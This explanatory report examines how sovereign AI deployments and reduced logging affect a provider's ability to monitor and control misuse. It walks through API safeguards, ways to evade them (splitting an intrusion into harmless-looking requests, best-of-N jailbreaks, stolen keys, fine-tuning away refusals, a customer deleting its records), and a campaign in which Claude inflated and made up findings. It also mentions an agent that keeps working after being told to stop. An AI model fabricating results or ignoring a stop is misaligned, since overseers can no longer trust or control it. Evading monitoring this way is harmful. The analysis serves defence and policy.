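# Sovereign AI deployments and the single safety-governed API: monitoring, updates, policy and the market

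## What a single API lets a provider control, and what local hosting changes

Most users of the strongest AI models reach them through an application programming interface (API), a hosted service to which software sends requests while the model stays on machines the customer never handles. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and offers it to others (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google), can monitor what passes through the service, change the model and close accounts. A single safety-governed API would be one hosted service for all countries, on which the provider applies the same safeguards, monitoring and rules to everyone. It is an ideal type that real services only approximate.

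Governments and regulated firms such as banks and hospitals increasingly ask for a sovereign deployment instead of a single API. A sovereign deployment is a model offered so that a country or its institutions control some of its location, operation, data or behaviour. The extent of that control varies widely. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found people using "AI sovereignty" for national language models, domestic chip factories and rules on where data may be stored.

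### Where controlled access came from

OpenAI later told a US government consultation that it had released its language model GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first, and published the full weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) after seeing no significant misuse. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights and sold access. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons in the post that launched its API. Sales would pay for research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and misuse would be easier to handle, because a company can't restrict access to weights it has already published if harmful uses emerge. Customers needed approval, and OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live. Central hosting therefore served both commercial and safety aims from the start, which is relevant whenever a provider defends it on safety grounds.

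*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the theory behind controlling a model through an API. Model weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. An API lets customers use the tool without giving them the information, much as a laboratory that prints DNA to order can screen each order without selling the printer. Shevlane distinguishes controls on use (who may ask for what) from controls on modification and reproduction. Controls on use depend on the other two because a customer who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its restrictions. The developer also cannot take the weights back or stop the customer from passing them on. Within a couple of years, the idea had become a standard part of risk management. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists it as a central access point where the provider can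 monitor activity and cut off users who misuse the model.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model to find a flaw in network software and write code that exploits it. The request could be ordinary security testing or the start of an attack.

Each API request carries a key tied to an account, so the provider can identify the customer and limit how much they send. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty controls at four large vendors, lists Anthropic's published caps as 50 requests a minute in the lowest tier and 4,000 in the fourth. Providers can also restrict access to particular models. Google, for example, asks customers for separate consent before they can use the most capable Claude models on its cloud.

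A real-time classifier comes next. This automated filter judges a request or answer as it passes through. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, each prompted or fine-tuned to catch a particular type of violation, and can run several at once. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI added classifiers for GPT-5.6 that work on activations, the internal signals a model produces as it computes.

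If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and that tendency is stored in the weights. If the model doesn't refuse, it writes an answer, which may go through another filter before reaching the programmer.

The provider then logs the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and they may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Cross-request detection, which finds misuse that shows only in a pattern over many requests, needs some record of those requests. For example, forty questions from the same account, each covering one part of an intrusion, may indicate an attack even if no single question would. Later review can also look for problems the user never intended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a guide for developers who use the company's current flagship model, describes checks for misaligned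 behaviour that run after the fact and raise alerts.

The last step is a warning, a suspension or a ban. Anthropic (2026) reported in the January edition of its *Transparency Hub* that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and in the July edition that it banned 11.4 million in the following half-year. Anthropic enforces its consumer terms and its list of supported countries as well as its rules on dangerous use, so the increase does not necessarily mean that misuse rose eightfold. The figures do indicate the scale on which a provider can act when it controls user accounts.

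When the same model runs on a computer that the buyer operates, the trained refusals are the only one of these steps that carries over automatically. The buyer decides who may log in, so the provider has no account to suspend. The classifier is separate software, which the buyer can install, replace or leave out. If the buyer keeps a log, it is stored on the buyer's premises.

Local hosting makes even refusals less secure, because an operator who holds the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Ansari sorts controls by what it takes to defeat them. Fine-tuning defeats those in the weights. Gates in the serving software still work unless whoever does the fine-tuning also controls that software, and external controls such as separate moderation, rate limits and suspension still work unless that person also controls the platform. A self-hosting operator controls the weights, the software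 and the platform. Against a hostile state that runs its own infrastructure, Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty controls inadequate and the other three partial.

Those ratings are one researcher's judgement and are based on a worst-case operator. A health ministry that hosts a model has its own reasons to filter requests and read logs. But it can't see activity across millions of other customers, as the provider can, so it would not know that an odd request in one country matches an attack in another.

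Shevlane considers ways a provider could keep some control over a local copy, including licence keys that expire and encrypted weights that perform well only with a secret key. He calls this an uphill struggle. An expiring licence could let the provider withdraw the model, but it would not show the provider how anyone had used it.

### Forms of sovereign deployment

With data residency, or regional storage, the provider stores customer content in a chosen region but may run the model elsewhere. With regional processing, the model also runs in that region. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but processing in only three. In both cases the provider still operates the service.

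In a partner-operated cloud, a local company runs a cloud built on a large foreign supplier's technology. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence group Thales, runs one built on Google's technology. The purpose is largely legal. US authorities can demand data from American companies under the CLOUD Act, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe the local operator, which controls administrative access, as a jurisdictional shield against such demands.

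A disconnected cloud works without a link to the supplier's network. Engineers call it air-gapped if it is physically isolated. Local staff with security clearance run it, mostly for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated some of these installations really are.

A buyer that hosts an open-weight model itself doesn't need a supplier's permission to keep using it. Anyone with the hardware can download the parameters, run them, inspect them and retrain them. A nationally trained model offers more control, because a domestic developer also chooses the training data and the behaviour the model is trained to show. India's IT ministry chose the company Sarvam AI for such a project. But many models sold as national start from another developer's weights. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, adapting American open-weight models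 remains the dominant approach to localisation.

The table shows the model provider's usual position. Contracts can change any row, and buyers combine deployment forms, for instance by running an open-weight model in a partner's cloud.

| Form | What the provider can still see | What the provider can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Regional storage | Live requests; logged content where the contract allows it | Model, filters, rules and access, directly |
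| Regional processing | The same, with the model running in the region | The same, though the choice of models may differ by region |
| Partner-operated cloud | What the local operator passes on | New versions, with the operator's cooperation |
| Disconnected cloud | Nothing live; only what local staff export | Nothing remotely; updates wait for local staff |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Nothing | Later releases, but no copy already downloaded |
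| Nationally trained model | A foreign provider sees nothing; the domestic developer sees what it hosts | A foreign provider changes nothing; the domestic developer updates what it hosts |

Labels like these only go so far, because two deployments with the same label can work quite differently. Four questions get at the difference in any given case:

1. Who can see misuse, and do they see single requests or patterns over many?
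2. Who can change or withdraw the model, and how fast?
3. Whose rules decide what the model may do?
4. How far does the buyer still depend on the supplier?

The answers can differ from one question to the next. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own machines controls the first three itself, but may still need Nvidia's chips and a foreign laboratory's next release. Ansari, following earlier work on computing sovereignty, distinguishes the territory where the machines are located, the nationality of the company that runs them and the nationality of the chip maker, and a single request can easily involve three countries.

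### The worry, and what people say against it

The safety worry is that monitoring, updates and rules split along national lines. Someone planning an attack could spread the work over a hosted service, a partner's cloud and a downloaded model, so that no operator sees enough of it to recognise the attack. A provider that discovers a way round its safeguards can fix its own service for every customer, but a disconnected installation keeps the flaw until local staff install the new version. Rules may also diverge, so a request the model declines in one country may succeed in another. These risks follow from how the systems work, but how often they occur and how much harm they do depend on the particular deployments.

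Much of the apparent variety, however, comes from separate deployments of the same few models. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the offers of the big American companies often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on them. OpenAI, for example, adapts its own models to local languages and needs rather than aiming to help countries own theirs. Where the weights are the same, the trained refusals start out the same, so rules probably diverge less than you would expect from the number of deployments. Sharing a model does much less to unify monitoring, since two operators running identical models still produce separate sets of logs.

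A central service also lets one company, or a government with power over that company, shut a model off everywhere. In June 2026, a US order shut two Claude models worldwide. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an implicit admission that the risk exists. Shevlane anticipated the complaint that controlled access centralises power, and answered that regulators or independent bodies could set the terms of access, while distributing copies gives each user freedom but gives the public no say over common standards. That seems right, but it assumes a regulator with authority over the provider, and most governments that buy American models have little such authority. Shevlane also argued for controlled access on the grounds that a developer could refuse governments that want AI for political repression.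 But a government with no such plans may still dislike having its access depend on a foreign company's opinion of it.

Model use has never all gone through a single API with uniform monitoring. Anthropic's models reach customers through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as its own service, and the safeguards differ between them. Google runs its own scan for child-abuse images on pictures sent to Claude, separate from Anthropic's filtering, and when its cloud customers log their requests to Claude, the logs go into a table that the customer owns. Some customers have contracts with zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions. OpenAI, for example, still holds suspected child-abuse images for manual review. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, approved customers can have this arrangement even for the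 first model that the company rates as Critical, its top risk level, for cyberattack capability. OpenAI has since added a form of customer-held monitoring, in which its automated checks run on records in storage that the customer controls. Open-weight models have always been outside every provider's monitoring.

A sovereign deployment should therefore be compared with a hosted service whose monitoring already has gaps. A hosted provider can later close some of these gaps, but nobody can do so for weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI, for example, approves each zero-retention customer and reserves the right to make a model ineligible for the arrangement, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

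## OpenAI's regional endpoints: the same service with different logs and models

Regional endpoints are the mildest form of sovereign deployment. An endpoint is the network address that software sends requests to, and OpenAI offers a separate one for each of ten regions. OpenAI operates them all, holds the model weights and decides who gets an account. The amount of customer traffic it records and the models it runs vary by region.

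OpenAI treats its online guide to data controls as the authoritative statement of these terms. The terms below are as of 23 November 2026 unless another date is given. OpenAI had changed some of them within the previous three months.

### What the logs hold and what customers can take out

OpenAI keeps two kinds of record on API customers. The first is an abuse-monitoring log of prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI can keep this log beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs the data to protect its services or other people from harm. The second is application state, the data a feature has to store to work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation.

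Customers can apply for one of two arrangements that reduce these records. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes the customer's content from the abuse log across the whole API, except for image and file inputs in rare cases. Zero data retention does the same and also stops OpenAI from storing some application state. For example, OpenAI ignores a request from the customer's software to save a response. The two arrangements are nearly identical for someone trying to detect misuse, and the difference matters more for the customer's privacy.

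Zero data retention doesn't cover uploaded files, batch jobs, saved conversations, hosted agents or fine-tuning, and these features can keep content until the customer deletes it. Even with zero data retention, prompt caching, which saves intermediate results so that a model needn't process a long prompt twice, can leave encrypted data for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model.

Both arrangements exclude only customer content from the log, so OpenAI can still keep metadata, including the fact that a classifier flagged a request, and it still knows how many requests each account sent. The exception for suspected child-abuse images also applies to both. OpenAI scans images and files as they arrive and must by law report such material.

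OpenAI can also restore some logging. Its right to withdraw a model from zero retention, mentioned in the previous section, also covers Modified Abuse Monitoring, and OpenAI uses it for one customer and one model at a time. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep exchanges that its classifiers flag as possible violations, and its staff may read them. A second arrangement, Private Retention, stores content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. Automated systems can check those logs, but staff can't read them unless the law requires it.

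OpenAI must notify a customer in writing before it starts Safety Retention. This does little harm when the customer is a bank and the problem is an employee or a stolen access key, since the notice goes to the bank, but it works badly when the customer itself is the suspect. The record also starts only after the notice, so investigators can't review earlier exchanges that OpenAI didn't store.

A company with reduced logging takes over part of the monitoring. It is responsible for making its own users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation or reporting the law requires.

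### Choosing a region changes the monitoring

A customer in the United States can store its data in the country and keep the ordinary 30-day log. For every other region, OpenAI requires the customer to get approval for its abuse-monitoring controls and sign a retention amendment. A Canadian firm that wants its data stored in Canada must therefore first move to Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention, even if it has no other reason to reduce logging.

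OpenAI states the condition without giving a reason, but privacy law is a likely one, at least in Europe. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that the EU's data-protection law and the rules on health and financial records make it awkward for European buyers to approve retention by the provider. A European endpoint would be of little use to a hospital if its patient notes sat in OpenAI's monitoring log for a month.

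The link is as old as the product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), the first European API projects came with zero data retention. Europe has since gained a wider choice, and a customer there can now qualify through any of four arrangements:

- zero data retention
- Modified Abuse Monitoring
- Private Retention
- Safety Retention

With the last two, European customers can now have regional handling while OpenAI keeps some content for safety checks, which is a move back towards monitoring. OpenAI lists only the first two for the other eight regions outside the United States. On a literal reading, if OpenAI moved a Japanese customer to Safety Retention for one model, the customer would no longer meet the condition for using that model with Japanese residency. OpenAI may handle such cases by separate agreement.

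All ten regions store content locally. They differ as follows.

| Region | Does OpenAI run models there? | Logging arrangement the customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | None; the default log is allowed |
| Europe (EEA and Switzerland) | Yes | Any of the four above |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, but only three models | Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention, plus separate approval for the region |
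| Australia | No | Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention |
| Canada | No | Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention |
| India | No | Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention |
| Japan | No | Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention |
| Singapore | No | Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention |
| South Korea | No | Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention |
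| United Kingdom | No | Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention |

In the seven storage-only regions, OpenAI may also hold customer content abroad temporarily while processing it. Even in the other three, the promise covers customer content but not what OpenAI calls system data, such as account details, billing and usage statistics. OpenAI may process and store system data anywhere. This weakens the service as a form of sovereignty but helps with safety, because OpenAI remains free to compare account activity across regions.

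Customers can also switch easily between regions. If a customer has the necessary approvals, a program using a key from a project with no fixed region can send one request to the American endpoint, the next to the European one and a third with no geographic limit. All three requests belong to the same account, which OpenAI can suspend in one step.

### The models differ too

OpenAI lists 30 models and model versions as eligible for data residency on its chat endpoint, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't limit Europe to a shorter list. In the UAE it runs only three: a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 Luna. None is a GPT-6 model, so a UAE customer who wants anything newer has to accept processing abroad. For batch jobs, OpenAI offers local storage in the UAE but not local processing.

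OpenAI has been adding to the models it runs in the UAE. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed GPT-5.2 as the only model running in the country for either ChatGPT or the API. By 30 October, OpenAI was also running GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna there for ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers, and by 26 November it offered them the whole GPT-5.6 family. The UAE still lags behind the global service, but the lag has shrunk within a few months. OpenAI's partnership with the UAE, which a later section covers, may have contributed.

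Europe's service also differs from the American one. OpenAI sells faster processing, called Fast mode, at a higher price, but European residency excludes it for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. It is less clear whether Europeans can use Astra with standard processing, because Astra is on the general list but isn't among the four models that OpenAI names as supporting European residency at standard speed. The storage-only regions have an even narrower choice of models, because OpenAI restricts residency for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra to the United States and Europe.

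OpenAI launched its newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra (the successor to GPT-6 Astra), on 17 November, as Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported. Six days later, neither was on the residency list for any region, including the United States, though OpenAI may have been slow to update the page.

A region limited to older models carries less risk from each successful misuse, because a less capable model gives an attacker less help. But trained refusals vary between versions, and OpenAI introduced its activation-based classifiers with GPT-5.6. Unless OpenAI has extended them to older models, two of the three models that run in the UAE lack these classifiers. The same request could therefore get different answers in Abu Dhabi and Frankfurt, even though OpenAI's usage policies apply in both places.

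### What a region costs

OpenAI charges 10% more for models released on or after 5 March 2026 when customers use them through a data-residency endpoint. The surcharge applies to the American endpoint as well as the foreign ones. Enterprise and education customers of ChatGPT pay nothing extra for residency.

Suppose a Dutch insurer sends 200 million tokens (fragments of text) a month to GPT-6.1 Sol and gets 40 million back. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists standard rates of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

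| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 200 × $2 | $400 |
| Output | 40 × $10 | $400 |
| Regional surcharge | 10% of $800 | $80 |
| Monthly total | | $880 |

The insurer would pay no surcharge if it had stayed with GPT-5.2, because that model came out before the cut-off. It is unclear whether a customer in a storage-only region such as Japan has to pay the surcharge. OpenAI's price list applies it to "regional processing" endpoints, but the data-controls guide applies it to data-residency endpoints in general.

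An extra $80 on an $800 bill is unlikely to decide whether a regulated insurer uses the service. Not having access to the newest model in the region can add more to the bill. The same monthly volume on GPT-6 Astra costs $4,000 at standard rates and $4,400 through a regional endpoint. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices a fifth lower for the new Astra, so that volume would cost $3,200 on the general service. As long as GPT-6.2 Astra is not on the residency list, the regional customer pays 37.5% more for an older model. OpenAI also claims that the new model needs fewer output tokens for the same work, which would widen the gap.

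### What OpenAI can no longer see

The previous section described an attacker who splits an intrusion into forty questions, each harmless on its own. If the attacker uses an ordinary American account, OpenAI may keep the text of all forty in its log for a month and can read them together. With a European account that has zero data retention, the real-time classifier still checks every question, but OpenAI keeps only the metadata. Those forty entries look like normal traffic if no question set off the classifier.

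OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which says that its existing safety systems for such customers judge each interaction separately, while some serious risks show only across several. Its examples include people who probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. Another case is an AI agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop, even though nobody intended any misuse. OpenAI's response is Private Safety Processing, a form of customer-held monitoring that the next section examines.

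Limited logs also make it harder for OpenAI to investigate past misuse. If it discovers a new way around its safeguards in May, it can search default customers' stored exchanges to see who used the method in April, but it has no such text for zero-retention customers. Flags from April won't help much, because the classifier missed the attempts that succeeded.

This loss of logs comes from customers' demand for privacy, not really from location. An American company can get zero data retention without choosing a region, and its traffic is then just as hard to review as a European customer's. Regional terms extend the loss to more customers by requiring them to accept reduced logging. OpenAI could relax that requirement without moving any servers, and it has already partly done so for Europe.

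The terms don't show how much misuse has gone undetected. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025) put the company's direct business customers at more than a million, but that figure doesn't show how many use a regional endpoint or reduced logging. A low number of detected cases among zero-retention customers would be weak evidence of safety, because the arrangement makes some kinds of misuse harder to detect. However, these customers have all gone through an approval process, so they are probably less likely to be malicious than someone who opens a new account with a credit card. The larger risk may come from their employees or from anyone who steals their keys.

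OpenAI still runs the classifiers, sets the usage policies and can suspend an account in any region. This leaves a safety team in a far better position than having no access at all. The team has mainly lost the ability to review a customer's earlier requests.

The buyer gains little independence. OpenAI decides which models run in a region, and it remains an American company wherever its servers are. Encryption only partly solves this. A buyer can use keys from its own key-management system to encrypt the application state that OpenAI stores, but OpenAI supports only the services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A European buyer that keeps its keys with a European supplier therefore has to sync them to one of those three American clouds.

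## Anthropic's 30-day logs and monitoring on customer-held records

The best-known case of a provider catching misuse across many requests dates from 2025. That November, Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and links with high confidence to the Chinese state, succeeded in a small number of cases.

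Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. The operators had divided the work into small technical tasks and posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences, so individual requests looked legitimate. The sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic needed stored records to work out the extent of the campaign over the next ten days. During that time, it also banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

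Some security researchers were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the model than ordinary users do. Anthropic claimed that Claude did 80–90% of the work itself, but also reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. These doubts are mainly about how autonomous the attack was, and they don't undermine the claim that Anthropic found a campaign in its own traffic, although outsiders can't check that claim either. The detection also came too late to stop some of the break-ins.

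Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, so its logs would not include any work that GTG-1002 did with another provider's model or a downloaded one.

### The rule for Covered Models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of logs for its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards, mainly against cyber and biological misuse, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic calls both "Covered Models", meaning models capable enough to warrant additional safeguards. By 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

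The rule applies on every platform, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Prompts and answers must be kept for at least 30 days and are then deleted automatically, unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them longer. The change affected only organisations with zero data retention, since Anthropic already kept records for everyone else. Three days after it took effect, a US order (covered in the next section) led Anthropic to suspend both models until 1 July.

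Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that logs are kept because some attacks are hard to recognise from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that judges each variation separately may stop most of them, but it won't detect the series. Espionage and extortion campaigns present the same difficulty. In September, Anthropic added that it had seen attackers use stolen business credentials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that each request from a stolen key looks ordinary, and only a change in the account's behaviour over time reveals the theft.

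These are good arguments for keeping records, but they don't establish how long to keep them. As Help Net Security points out, Anthropic argues for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that detection requires 30 days. A 30-day log would also never contain the full record of an attack spread over two months.

The rule can also leave some of a company's requests unlogged. A customer can turn on retention for one workspace (a separate area of its account) and keep zero retention in the others. Requests to a Covered Model from a zero-retention workspace fail, but older models still work there. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic also told customers it would not impose the rule on the latest version of Opus, another of its model lines. A thief with access to both kinds of workspace could use Fable for the hardest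 parts of an intrusion and do the rest with other models in a zero-retention workspace.

### One rule, several sets of logs

Many companies choose Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers Amazon's cloud customers models from several developers, partly because their data stays with Amazon. At the June launch, however, Bedrock customers who wanted the new models had to allow data sharing with Anthropic, so their content left Amazon's boundary.

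That arrangement had changed by 26 July, and Anthropic's help page stated that retained Bedrock data stayed in Amazon's cloud. Amazon requires a setting called aws_review for Fable 5.1, which followed at the end of August. According to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a Hong Kong college's copy of an Amazon announcement, Amazon keeps prompts and answers within its own boundary for human safety review under this setting. Customers no longer have to share them with Anthropic.

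Google likewise keeps the records for the version of Claude it manages. Anthropic handles them for its own API and for Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that runs through Amazon under Anthropic's terms. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also names Anthropic as the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, for Claude in Microsoft's cloud.

The 30-day rule therefore never brought all the records into one log. An attacker who used both a Bedrock account and a direct Anthropic account would leave records with two companies.

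### What regulated customers objected to

Anthropic's staff could not, by default, read conversations in the logs the company held. A small group of approved reviewers could open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and the system recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not alter. Customers could also add their own encryption keys.

This did not satisfy many banks, law firms and drug companies. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes two obstacles. A firm that lets a new supplier store sensitive data has to notify its own customers, amend contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Rules may also limit who can read privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. These firms already have staff with the right training and clearance, and wanted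 them to review any flags.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raised the possibility of government access, noting that the 30 days matched a period in a White House executive order. That order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share new models with the government before release. The match is weak evidence, because the scheme is about models rather than customers' prompts. The CLOUD Act gives foreign buyers a better reason for concern, since a provider that keeps a month of prompts has more to hand over to US authorities than one that keeps none.

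Anthropic warned that its 30-day log policy would be unpopular and could damage its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to Metz's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models, with a new monitoring system to make this safer. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two policies, and regulated buyers could do the same. Less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced its own system.

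### Two systems for checking records in place

Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can check records that the customer stores, as can OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. The table describes the versions with customer-held storage.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | Storage the customer controls | The customer's own account with a cloud company |
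| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the software reads | Prompts and answers across related interactions | Prompts and answers from a rolling window of traffic |
| What the customer receives | A full alert | An alert with details of the exchanges concerned |
| What the provider receives | The category and severity of the alert | An alert, without access to the exchanges |
| Who reviews the alert | The customer can investigate; OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer's staff |
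| If the customer does nothing | OpenAI can still act on the account | Anthropic still controls access, but has not set out when it would act |

Customer-held keys keep the provider's staff out of the stored records, but the customer must still let the provider's monitoring software read the text to check it. The companies' promise that employees won't see the content doesn't cover their programs. That may be enough for a bank whose rules restrict which people may see a document, but a foreign ministry that distrusts American suppliers would still be letting a program written in San Francisco search its files.

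According to Metz, OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model processes them. This would hide more from the company than either monitoring system does. It would also complicate the real-time classifiers, which would presumably have to run inside the same sealed environment as the model.

Anthropic's system has three options, which customers can use in any combination: storage in the customer's cloud account, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A customer could, for instance, hold the records itself and still let Anthropic's reviewers look at flagged cases. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills for storage and for reading, writing and moving the data.

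The storage services Anthropic names belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the cloud service runs Anthropic's scanning software. A European customer therefore gains control over who can open its records but still depends on one American company for the model and probably on another for storage. The customer gets no say over the model, and Anthropic says none of the options changes how the model behaves.

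OpenAI also has a version in which the records stay on its own servers, the Private Retention arrangement from the previous section. OpenAI now presents it as part of Private Safety Processing. In August, OpenAI said customers would hold the keys to these records, and its current guide refers readers to a white paper for details. A customer outside the United States could presumably combine the customer-held version with a regional endpoint, since zero retention already meets OpenAI's condition for regional storage.

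It isn't clear how much history Anthropic's software compares at once. The customer must keep 30 days of records, and Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software would run occasional 15-minute scans. If each scan takes 15 minutes and covers the whole month, it could find an attack spread over several weeks. If it covers only 15 minutes of traffic, it would miss most slow attacks, and the 30-day records would add little to automated detection. The first reading fits better with Anthropic's stated aim of linking activity across time and accounts.

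### Who answers the alert

When software flags an apparent intrusion, the customer is often in the best position to find out whether it is real. A bank's security team, for example, knows whether it hired people to test its network that week and can ask the employee whose key sent the requests. Anthropic's system gives the team the exchanges that led to the alert.

The team must have time to look, however. Help Net Security notes that the customer must staff the alert queue. A large bank has people on duty through the night, but a small law firm may not see a Friday evening alert until Monday, and a thief with one of its keys could use the model all weekend. Anthropic's September announcement mentioned alerts only to the customer, but by November Turow was saying that Anthropic would also get one. Anthropic could then step in, but it would have to decide whether to do so without seeing the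 exchanges, and it has published no deadline after which it would intervene.

The alert also warns a customer that is itself behind the misuse, as does the notice that OpenAI sends before Safety Retention. A government agency that wants help with offensive cyber operations would have its own staff review the alert, and may see nothing wrong with the activity that triggered it. The agency would also control the storage, so it might be able to delete records or block the software's access. If the provider noticed this, it could respond by cutting off the model.

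OpenAI makes enforcement decisions itself, which works better against dishonest customers. But it can base them only on an alert's category and severity and the account metadata it already keeps. A security company that tests networks could trigger the same alert as a criminal. Customers can appeal and share evidence from their own records, so an honest customer can probably clear the matter up, though its work may be interrupted first. If OpenAI tries to avoid such interruptions by acting only on the most severe alerts, it will let more real misuse through.

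### An illustration of what pooling adds

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose attackers find a new way around a model's safeguards and use it in one of every million requests. A provider with a pooled log of 200 million requests has 200 examples of the attack. If 20 customers instead keep separate logs of 10 million requests each, each log contains only 10.

Whether 10 examples are enough depends on how many innocent requests look similar. Suppose there are normally four such lookalikes per million requests, and simple monitoring software can't tell them from attacks, so it can only detect a rise in the total. The number of lookalikes also varies by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number if the requests are independent.

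| | One pooled log | Each of 20 separate logs |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 million | 10 million |
| Attacks | 200 | 10 |
| Innocent lookalikes expected | 800 | 40 |
| Typical chance variation | About 28 | About 6.3 |
| Attacks divided by chance variation | About 7 | About 1.6 |

In the pooled log, the total rises from about 800 to 1,000. That increase is seven times the usual variation and very unlikely to be chance. In one of 20 separate logs, the total rises from about 40 to 50. One or two of the 20 would reach 50 by chance even without an attack, so software that raised an alert at 50 would regularly give customers false alarms. Splitting a log into *n* equal parts weakens this kind of signal by a factor of √*n*, which is about 4.5 for 20 logs.

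The calculation assumes that the attacks are spread evenly. If all 200 instead came through one customer's stolen key, that customer's log would contain 200 attacks and about 40 lookalikes, and the rise would be over 30 times the usual variation. This signal would be clearer than in the pooled log, where the same 200 attacks sit among 800 lookalikes. Separate logs can work well against a thief who uses one company's account, but they work poorly against a new method that many unrelated people each try a few times, or a group that spreads its requests over accounts at many companies.

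A provider would lose only part of its pooled view if some customers moved their records to their own storage. If those customers accounted for half the traffic, the provider would still have 100 attacks among 400 lookalikes, and the attacks would raise the count by five times its usual variation. The loss depends on how much traffic moves and whether attackers favour the accounts that move.

### Whether returned signals restore the pooled view

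When customers hold their logs separately, alerts from their systems still let the provider spot some patterns across accounts. If the software detects the same method in 20 separate logs, the provider gets 20 alerts and can suspect a common cause. It can then compare the accounts' metadata, for instance to see whether the requests came at the same times.

But the software has to recognise the method before it can send an alert. In the illustration, none of the separate logs shows a clear rise, so the provider may get no alerts to add up. The alerts are also vague. Twenty reports of serious cyber misuse could come from one campaign or twenty unrelated incidents, and a provider that can't read the exchanges would have trouble telling which.

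A provider could better detect a rise spread across customers without collecting any prompts. Each customer's software could report how many requests fell into each of many narrow categories, even when the number was too low for an alert. If twenty customers each reported 50 requests in a category, the total of 1,000 would show the provider the same rise as a pooled log. This would work only for patterns someone had thought to count, and very detailed counts might reveal something about a customer's business. In OpenAI's August description, only category and severity go back to the company. Anthropic hasn't specified what its own copy of an alert contains.

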